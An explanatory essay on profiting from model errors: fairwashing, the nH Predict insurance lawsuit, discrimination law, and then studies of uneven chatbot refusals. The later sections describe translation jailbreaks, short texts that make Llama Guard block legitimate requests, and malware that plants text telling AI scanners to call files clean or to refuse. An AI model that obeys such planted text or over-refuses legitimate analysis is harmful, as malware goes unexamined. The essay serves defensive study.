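Fairwashing exploits the differences between an unfair model and a simpler model that imitates it. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji and colleagues, introduced the term and an automated method for doing it. The program generates many simple models that imitate an unfair one, and searches for those that agree with it closely but score better on a chosen measure of fairness. In experiments with models trained on real data, it found sets of rules that matched most of the unfair model's decisions while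 appearing considerably fairer. The method can also explain single decisions. For example, a woman rejected by the unfair model might receive a short rule about years of experience, which fits her case and has nothing to do with her sex.

The two hiring models show how an explanation can be both faithful and misleading. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, they disagree about only 80 of the 1,000 applicants. The employer could use the lopsided model to make decisions and give an auditor the even model as an explanation with 92% fidelity. But the 80 disagreements contain all of the bias. The lopsided model accepts 40 men whom the even model would have rejected and rejects 40 women whom it would have accepted.

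Later experiments suggest that fairwashing is hard to catch. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that a fairwashed explanation can also work for people it wasn't designed for. A company could therefore prepare one for applicants who are suing it, then reuse it to justify later decisions. An explanation made for one unfair model can also work for another. The researchers propose measuring the risk by finding the fairest and least fair explanations that still have high fidelity. If these differ greatly in fairness, high fidelity is weak evidence that the real model is fair.

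### How an auditor could find out

An auditor's best protection is to test the model's decisions instead of relying on the company's explanation of them. With access to the real model, the auditor can run it on cases the company has never seen. A model that passed one of 20 tests by luck will probably fail the next one. The auditor should also choose the groups and fairness measures before seeing any results, as scientists do to prevent p-hacking.

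If the company offers a simplified model as an explanation of the real one, the auditor should look at the cases where the two models disagree. In the hiring example, fidelity is 92% for both men and women, so comparing those figures would not reveal the bias. The auditor has to check the direction of the disagreements to find it, because each one favours a man or harms a woman.

These tests can show that a model is biased, but not that somebody chose it because of the bias. To investigate intent, the auditor needs a record of every model the company trained, its results for each group and the reasons for the final choice. A company that wants to hide its intent may not keep these records or hand them over voluntarily. A court can order it to disclose the records it has, as one did in a lawsuit about another way to profit from a model's errors.

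### Errors that few people contest

A company doesn't need to hide a model's errors if the people affected seldom challenge them. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of patients accuse America's largest health insurer of relying on this. The case concerns post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

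The tool at issue, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient should need care. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also say it set targets for keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

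Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate but kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Neither figure is well supported, though news reports have widely repeated both. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs say were reversed. They state it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. The 0.2% comes from a study by the health research organisation KFF of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage.

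Even if 90% is the right reversal rate, it isn't the tool's error rate. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so unappealed denials may have been correct more often. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent paperwork the insurer didn't have the first time.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 310,000 denials, about a tenth of the total, while 2.8 million went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, but if only one in four were, there were more than twice as many uncorrected errors as corrected ones. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of treatment,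 so they don't measure nH Predict.

### UnitedHealth's answer and the state of the case

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies all the central allegations, including the error rate, the reliance on patients not appealing and the 1% target. The company says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than its own plans. Its subsidiary Optum maintains that nH Predict is a care-planning tool and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm alert, reports this position and the main rulings.

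The court dismissed most of the original claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plaintiffs may still argue that UnitedHealth breached its contract with them and its duty of good faith. Those claims depend on the insurer's promise that physicians and clinical staff would make the coverage decisions. The court could therefore decide the case without determining how often nH Predict was wrong.

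On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a large body of documents. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, lists seven categories of request, six of which the judge granted at least in part. The documents include internal analyses of nH Predict, projected savings, and the pay and performance reviews of staff who handled these claims. Some date back to January 2017, before the tool came into use. The judge wanted a baseline because a US Senate subcommittee had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the plaintiffs' claims, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. The public may not learn much from the documents, since ArentFox Schiff expects them to remain confidential.

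In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the promised review of claims (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which protects prices filed with a regulator from challenge in court. The plaintiffs objected that the company could have raised this defence in 2023. On 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth raise it anyway and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). When UnitedHealth filed its answer three days later, the court had not yet decided whether to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients.

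### How much a wrong denial is worth

Whatever the court decides about UnitedHealth, any insurer can save money through wrong denials if few patients appeal. Suppose a wrong denial saves the insurer an amount S. A share *a* of patients who receive a wrong denial appeal, and a share *r* of those appeals succeed. There are three possible outcomes:

- The patient doesn't appeal, with probability 1 − *a*. The insurer keeps S.
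- The patient appeals and loses, with probability *a*(1 − *r*). The insurer keeps S.
- The patient appeals and wins, with probability *ar*. The insurer pays for the care and keeps nothing.

The expected gain is therefore S × [(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)], which simplifies to S × (1 − *ar*).

The gain stays above zero unless every patient appeals and wins. A penalty for each reversal could remove it. If the insurer had to pay a penalty P whenever it lost an appeal, the gain would fall to S × (1 − *ar*) − P × *ar*, which is zero when P = S × (1 − *ar*) ÷ *ar*. For a denial that saves $10,000, the results are:

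| Assumption | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Expected gain | Penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' figures | 0.2% | 90% | $9,982 | about $5.5 million |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | $9,040 | about $94,000 |
| Hypothetical: half of patients appeal | 50% | 90% | $5,500 | about $12,200 |

The weakness of the plaintiffs' figure for the appeal rate matters little here, because the insurer would keep about 90% of the saving even at the market-wide rates. Fairer appeals alone wouldn't change this much. If every appeal succeeded but only 12% of patients appealed, the expected gain would still be $8,800. Doubling the appeal rate, with the reversal rate still at 80%, would reduce it further, to $8,080.

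Several things keep patients from appealing. Medicare's process has five stages, starting with the insurer and ending at the Medicare Appeals Council. The patients are often ill, and their care continues during the appeal only if someone pays for it. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth asked for new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that it could restart the process. UnitedHealth denies this. If an insurer did this, the formula would understate its gain, because it could deny the same patient several times.

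The formula leaves out the cost of handling appeals, the customers an insurer may lose and the risk of fines or lawsuits. It also uses rates for all denials, although patients may contest wrong ones more often. It shows that an insurer has an incentive but does not show that the insurer acts on it. The same incentive exists when people make the decisions, but a model can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients at little extra cost.

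### Does knowing about a bias prove intent?

The nH Predict plaintiffs don't have to prove that UnitedHealth meant to discriminate, because they are suing over a broken promise. Someone who accuses an organisation of masking has a harder task. US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) describes disparate treatment as decisions that directly consider a forbidden characteristic, such as race, and disparate impact as conduct that looks neutral but has a discriminatory effect. Barocas adds that disparate treatment can be formal or intentional, and disparate impact is unlawful when it is unjustified or avoidable. Masking is intentional, so it counts as disparate treatment if a claimant can prove the intent.

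Knowledge of a bias isn't enough to prove intent. The leading case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a state law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators knew the law would hurt women's chances. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It said that to show a discriminatory purpose, a claimant must prove that the decision-maker acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have also used its definition in other discrimination cases.

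This distinction separates an employer who wants a bias from one who tolerates it. Suppose the lopsided hiring model is the only one the company has. Its managers know about the bias but need some way to sort applications, so they are probably acting in spite of the harm. If they also have the even model, which costs the same and works just as well, that need no longer explains why they chose the lopsided one. A court can infer intent from circumstances, and a choice with no other plausible reason is strong evidence. The evidence is stronger still if the managers compared the results for men and women just before they chose, or deleted the even model afterwards.

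However, companies can usually find some reason for choosing the lopsided model. They might say that it ran faster or that its supplier offered better support. The claimant then has to show that the stated reason was a pretext, which is difficult without internal documents.

Disparate impact law exists partly for cases like this, because it doesn't require proof of intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a claimant first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Barocas and Selbst worried that this would be too easy for employers, since data mining is designed to find traits that predict performance. But the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt, and the even model would be an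 excellent one.

### Federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. By August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission had stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026) notes in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that this matched the position of other federal agencies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending.

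The CFPB has also eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Their lawsuit was the second against the new rules, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

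An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so job applicants can still sue on that basis, and some states have similar laws. But an applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell how the model treats everyone else. A federal agency can demand a company's records and compare thousands of decisions. The agencies now bring only disparate treatment cases, so their investigators have to prove intent, which masking conceals.

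### The defence

The best defence for a company that uses a biased model is that every available model makes errors, so somebody will bear them whichever one it picks. If the company went back to human recruiters, they might reject a larger number of qualified applicants and be just as biased. Their bias would also be harder to detect, because people may lie about their reasons or not know them, whereas an auditor can run a model on the same application twice and change only the name.

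Trying to remove a bias carries legal risks too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few black candidates had scored well enough. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the court held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. Barocas and Selbst warned that changing a model's results after the fact is also legally disputed. A company might therefore leave a biased model alone on the honest advice of its lawyers. Choosing a fairer model before using it on anyone is probably safer than overturning results that people have already earned, but the law is unsettled.

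These arguments are strong when the company has no better option. Suppose human recruiters would wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants of either sex. The lopsided model wrongly rejects 2% of qualified men and 18% of qualified women, so replacing the recruiters with it would help the men greatly and the women slightly. A company with no other model could reasonably use it while looking for a fairer one.

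But if the company also has the even model, which wrongly rejects 10% of each group, the recruiters' record doesn't excuse choosing the lopsided one. The company would have to explain why it preferred a model that rejects 45 qualified women to one that rejects 25. The defence also depends on evidence of how often the company's own staff are wrong, which companies don't always measure. UnitedHealth's position in the nH Predict case is different, since it says that physicians were making the decisions.

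## What do uneven refusals by chatbots allow?

Unlike employers and insurers, who may profit from errors in models they run, chatbot users don't run the model. They can still look for gaps in its refusals by rewording a request as often as they like, for example by changing the target group or the language. How useful a gap is depends on its size, the quality of the answer, and what else the user could have tried.

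### The same request with a different target

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than others. They took 800 harmful requests, such as requests for text that demeans a group, and made a version of each for 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, which produced 32,800 prompts. Since the rest of the wording stayed the same, any difference in refusals had to come from the group's name or from chance.

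All three models refused unusually often when the target was Mexicans and unusually rarely when it was Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religions, they refused most for Jews and Muslims and least for Taoists. They refused less often for heterosexuals than for people of any other sexual orientation. Gemini and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for men or women. GPT-4o's refusals did not differ significantly by gender, but every other combination of model and characteristic showed a significant difference.

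Another 9,600 prompts combined two characteristics, as in "Mexican men". When the models refused often for one group and rarely for the other, they generally refused often for the combination.

These guardrails mostly favour groups that face discrimination, but they don't seem to reflect a consistent judgement about who is vulnerable. Taoists had the least protection of any religion, although they are a small minority in the United States, where all three developers are based. Perhaps the developers' safety training contained many examples about some groups and few about others, but the study did not investigate the cause. Some people might still defend giving persecuted minorities more protection, because hateful text about them can do more damage than the same text about a majority.

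Someone who wants hateful text can get it more easily about groups that the model protects less, and may be able to adapt it to a group that the model protects. When Khorramrouz and Levy tried adapting text this way with Llama, their annotators judged that nearly nine in ten attempts succeeded, though some of the adapted text was milder than the original. They did not try this with the other two models.

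### Newer tests of target groups

A larger study found much smaller gaps. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. One test used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about different groups. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful output for 0.20% of the prompts about women (one in 500) and 0.04% of those about Muslims (one in 2,500). The first rate is five times the second, but an abuser would hardly notice the difference.

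The main exception was disability, which the earlier study had not covered. Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful output for 9% of prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of the 21 models.

The ToxiGen prompts about each group are different texts, so some of the variation may come from the prompts. The two AI models that graded the answers also disagreed substantially about which ones were harmful. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point therefore mean little. The 21 models don't include the commercial chatbots that most people use, so the study can't show whether those have closed the gap.

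A guardrail that reacts strongly to a group's name can also block harmless requests about that group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. They refused most often on a dataset with many group names, where one model refused almost a third of the requests. The name apparently makes models more likely to treat any request as dangerous, much as second-language grammar led the rental site's filter to mistake honest messages for scams.

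Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had ChatGPT invent short autobiographies and placed them before requests to GPT-3.5. The model refused 44% of right-leaning political requests from supposed conservatives and 76% from supposed liberals. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from supposed conservatives and 40% from supposed liberals.

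GPT-3.5 also refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often when the user claimed to be a woman or Asian American. This result is less certain, because the refusal rate also changed between different autobiographies for the same ethnic group. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study shows why such a gap would be easy to exploit, since users can claim any identity.

### Translation as a way past the guardrail

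Developers have done most of their safety training in English. In 2023, Yong and colleagues showed that harmful requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards when translated into a low-resource language, one with little digital text for models to learn from. Deng and colleagues found a similar weakness with a set of test prompts called MultiJail. Dahir (2026) recounts both findings in *SomaliBench Eval*.

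That loophole has since narrowed in many leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models. The study covered 81,900 prompt-response pairs in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. On average, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

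Three models accounted for nearly all of the average gap. Mistral Large 3 gave unsafe answers 8.8 percentage points more often in low-resource languages, and two small models, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, did so 9.4 and 17.4 points more often. The gap was half a point or less for every OpenAI and Anthropic model. The paper's detailed results show a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although its summary says that Google's models were within one point. Several other models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, were slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

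A small gap means that a guardrail works about equally well in different languages, but it may work poorly in all of them. More than a fifth of the answers in high-resource languages were unsafe. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers may have prepared their models for prompts like these.

Harmful requests written for particular cultures may be a harder test. *TukaBench* (2026) put such requests, undisguised, to commercial models in African languages. Depending on the language, GPT-5.2 refused between 57% and 84% of the requests, Grok 4.3 between 54% and 74%, and Claude Sonnet 5 between 30% and 72%. Refusal rates therefore still vary widely in recent commercial models. However, a low refusal rate doesn't show how often a model gave a harmful answer, because some of its answers may have been unusable.

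### When the answer makes no sense

Dahir put 100 harmful requests in English, and the same 100 in Somali, to four small open-weight models from 2024. Besides refusals and compliant answers, there was a third category for answers that were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language:

| Model | Refused in English (of 100) | Refused in Somali (of 100) | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
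| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

The gap in refusals between English and Somali ranges from 40 percentage points for Gemma to 93 for Llama. Llama refused every request in English, but 81 of its 93 Somali answers that weren't refusals were unclear, so counting all 93 as harmful would overstate how unsafe it is in Somali. Aya has a gap of 78 points even though it complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4) than in English (17).

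Even the count of 30 compliant answers in Somali overstates the danger, because Dahir, a native speaker, judged only nine of them to be coherent Somali, all from Gemma. The models also did badly in a separate test of 50 harmless requests, where Gemma stayed on topic in 62% of its answers, Llama in 6% and Qwen in none.

Most of the gap for Llama, Qwen and Aya therefore reflects their inability to write Somali, which also makes them of little use to a criminal working in that language. Gemma is more worrying because it writes better Somali. As a model becomes more fluent in a language, a weak guardrail in that language becomes more useful to abusers.

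Gibberish can also make a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but more unrelated or meaningless ones. The lower count may therefore reflect poor translation rather than a stronger guardrail. On the older models in that study, harmful requests spread over a conversation succeeded much more often than single messages. Even in English, they worked 53% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

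Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English. It refused only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, all West African languages.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while many of the others presented the same aim as history, folklore or fiction, so the framing changed along with the language. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases and could have mistaken a refusal in Yoruba for compliance. There were also only 14 requests per language, so a single answer shifts the rate by seven percentage points. The study still documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages to a request that the model refused in English.

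### Why a model may answer a request it represents as harmful

When a model grants a harmful request in a low-resource language, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) looked inside three small open-weight models to find out which. Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

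The researchers compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in ten high-resource languages and found a pattern that distinguished the two. They then scored new requests by how strongly the pattern appeared. In low-resource languages, harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

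Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 50. In English, harmful requests score about 80 and harmless ones about 20. In a low-resource language, harmful requests score about 45 and harmless ones about 10. The model still represents the two kinds differently, but it answers both because both score below 50. As with face recognition, a single threshold produces unequal errors, but here the errors are harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

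When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Strengthening it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although those languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones.

A model may need only a small adjustment for each language. Aziz and colleagues recalibrated the models, without retraining them, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The models had refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Recalibration raised that difference to 54.5 points, though some harmful requests still got through.

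This explanation works less well for some languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, in Bashkir and Tajik. It failed to refuse 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English. Its internal activity barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones in either language. Strengthening the English refusal pattern lowered the failure rates, but they stayed above 40%. The model may often fail to represent the harm clearly in these languages. Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of these answers may have been as useless as the Somali ones.

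Weaker evidence suggests that larger models have the same problem. Lee and colleagues studied cases in which a model refused one version of a request but granted another in a different language or setting. In about a third of the cases where they could read the model's written reasoning, the reasoning identified the user's manipulation but the final answer showed no sign of it. An AI model classified the cases, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the result suggests that failure to refuse a request the model represents as harmful is not limited to small models or low-resource languages.

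### Why Korean can make a model more cautious

Changing the language of a request sometimes makes a model safer. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 requests about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive sites. The requests included manipulation, such as role play, meant to get past the guardrail. Professional translators put the requests into Korean and, where a request mentioned American places or institutions, also made versions with Korean equivalents. The researchers scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. Using Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and replacing American places or institutions with Korean ones lowered it by about 4.

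One possible reason is that the manipulation worked less well after translation. The people who wrote the requests had refined them by trial and error on models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and a trick that depends on exact English wording may not work in Korean. The researchers checked this by reducing the requests to one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages then fell to less than one percentage point.

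That average combines opposite results from two kinds of model. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which outsiders can't download, complied about 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. Korean itself seems to have acted as a warning sign for them. The five open-weight models from other international developers complied about 6 points more often in Korean. They had seemed cautious because the manipulation was weakened, and once it no longer was, they showed the familiar weakness in languages other than English.

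This caution is not very precise. Some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, which makes them less useful to honest Korean speakers. Changing the country in a request also had inconsistent effects. One model explained how to acquire an illegal gun in an American city but refused to do so for a Korean city. Another refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

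An abuser can't rely on translation to get past refusals, because whether a chatbot refuses more or less often in another language depends on the model, the language and the wording of the request. A gap becomes a known failure only when someone has tested that particular combination, although a chatbot user can try one very quickly.

### How much the gaps help an abuser

Someone who meets a refusal can switch to a different model instead of translating the request or choosing a less protected target. Some open-weight models refuse very little. In tests by Hasan and Biswas, a small DeepSeek model complied with 30% of harmful prompts in English, while an equally small Qwen model complied with 0.16%. Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter it so that it refuses less. Aziz and colleagues confirmed this in experiments.

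Refusal gaps in commercial chatbots are of little extra use to an abuser who can run an open-weight model good enough for the task. Most models can easily write hateful text in English. The gaps matter more to people who have only a popular chatbot because they lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves.

Uneven refusals also matter when the commercial model is much better at the task. A propagandist who wants fluent Somali would get mostly nonsense from three of the four small models that Dahir tested. A commercial chatbot that writes Somali well but has a weak Somali guardrail would be far more useful. The MultiJail results are reassuring about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the languages tested, but Somali was not one of them, and *TukaBench* found that even newer models refuse unevenly in African languages.

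All of these studies tested models with researchers' prompts, so they can't show how often real abusers exploit the gaps. The news reports that Marchal and colleagues collected can't show this either, because someone who quietly obtains hateful text in another language is unlikely to make the news.

Developers can't close the gaps simply by making their models refuse more. Across the 21 models that Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Extra refusals also inconvenience honest users, and some attackers have learned to provoke them.

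## How does malware exploit the refusals of AI security tools?

Some malware authors plant text in their files so that AI security tools will refuse to examine the files. The text typically resembles a dangerous request, such as one for help with a weapon. If the tool stops reading there and nobody follows up, the malicious code in the rest of the file goes unexamined. This exploits over-refusal, since examining malware is a legitimate task.

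### How a language model reads a suspicious file

Security software has long compared files with known malware and run them in a sealed environment to see what they do. Some tools now also extract the readable text from a suspicious file and send it to a language model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. The model's answer goes to a human analyst or is used in an automatic verdict.

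The readable text includes comments, which are notes programmers leave for one another. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so an attacker can write anything in them without affecting the malware. But the language model receives the comments together with the analyst's question. ESET's *GuardBreaker* explains that today's models can't reliably distinguish instructions they should trust from content they shouldn't.

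Attackers can put instructions in malware for the AI model that scans it, such as an instruction to report that the file is harmless. They can also include text that looks dangerous, to try to trigger the guardrail and make the model refuse to continue. If the model obeys the instructions, it gives a false verdict that looks like any other clean result. When it refuses, the tool can detect that the verdict is missing, so its designers can decide what should happen next. Removing the guardrail would prevent the refusal, but the model might still obey the attacker.

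### How a short text can block almost every request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that a short text can make a guardrail refuse legitimate requests. In their scenario, an attacker tampers with the software that someone uses to reach a chatbot, so that it adds the text to every request. If the guardrail blocks those requests, the user can no longer use the chatbot. They didn't study malware analysis.

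The main target was Llama Guard, a series of models from Meta that classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. A program searched for short texts that didn't look obviously harmful but made the classifier block harmless requests, including maths problems, programming tasks and reading comprehension questions. With access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, the program found texts of about 30 characters, made only of English words, that caused the model to block over 97% of these requests.

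The attack was weaker when the program could only send requests and observe the answers:

| Model | What the attacker could use | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's weights | 84–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its answers only | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Its answers only | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Its answers only | 12–16% |
| GPT-4o | A text made for Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

The ranges reflect where the text appeared in the request. It worked best at a fixed position, and worst at a random one.

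Each new version of Meta's Llama Guard was easier to exploit. The first blocked an average of 76% of requests across seven versions of the attack that used the weights, the second blocked 90%, and the third blocked 93%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers had paid too little attention to deliberately provoked false positives. Researchers had concentrated on false negatives.

The researchers tried two existing defences against manipulated text. Both made the attack less effective, but the guardrail then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones even when nobody was attacking it.

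GPT-4o held up much better, and so did Google's Gemini in a similar test. All these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But malware authors have an easier task than the attacker in this experiment, because they control the whole file and so their text doesn't have to be short or inconspicuous.

### Planted text in real malware

In June 2026, planted text appeared in a campaign called Hades. The attackers hid malware in packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and targeted bioinformatics software in particular. The malware steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket found the first 37 malicious files in 19 packages.

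According to ESET, Socket found that some PyPI packages contained fake instructions and text likely to trigger a refusal ahead of the malicious code. Another company, StepSecurity, found text in the same broader campaign that instructed any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers therefore tried to exploit both the tendency of models to follow instructions and their tendency to refuse.

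It isn't clear that either attempt worked. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) says in its headline that scanners skip the malicious code. ESET describes the planted text only as an attempt to interfere with scanners and doesn't name any scanner that the text fooled.

Defenders found much of the campaign quickly. Socket's AI detector identified the first 37 files, according to Plushcap's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, a summary of Socket's findings. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes how attackers published malicious versions of six more packages on 8 June, and how another security company quarantined them all within 30 minutes. These files may not have contained the planted text, so the quick response doesn't prove that the trick failed.

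In August, ESET reported a clearer attempt to provoke a refusal. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets the transport and energy sectors, had used a script against a target in Ukraine to install MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware. A comment in the script contained a fake request for help with building a nuclear weapon. Researchers had previously seen the group pass targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*).

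The comment did nothing when the script ran, so it was probably meant to stop an AI tool from reading the rest of the script. That purpose also fits the group's other recent malware, some of which checked whether conventional analysis tools were running. However, BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that no public report names a product that the comment fooled.

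The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. If a tool refuses to read a file and then lets it through, the tool's owner may never learn why it missed the malware, and a company that does find out has little reason to disclose it. Controlled tests are a better guide to how effective planted text is.

### How often does it work?

The most extensive study of planted text comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They belonged to four families, or groups of closely related malware: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Every sample contained ordinary language intended to influence an automated analysis.

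In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs. This figure covers planted text in general, so it isn't the rate at which models refused.

A trick that works 35% of the time is still attractive to attackers because it takes almost no effort. An attacker who sends the same malware to many organisations needs only some of their tools to fail. But a defender can run the analysis more than once. If each run had an independent 35% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.35³, or about 4%. The runs probably aren't independent, though. A text that fools a model once may fool it every time, in which case the defender would do better to use a different model.

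The oldest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Google has reported its use in real attacks. Its first two lines are a comment addressed to AI tools that falsely describes the program as harmless. The comment is meant to make the model obey or believe it, and doesn't rely on a refusal.

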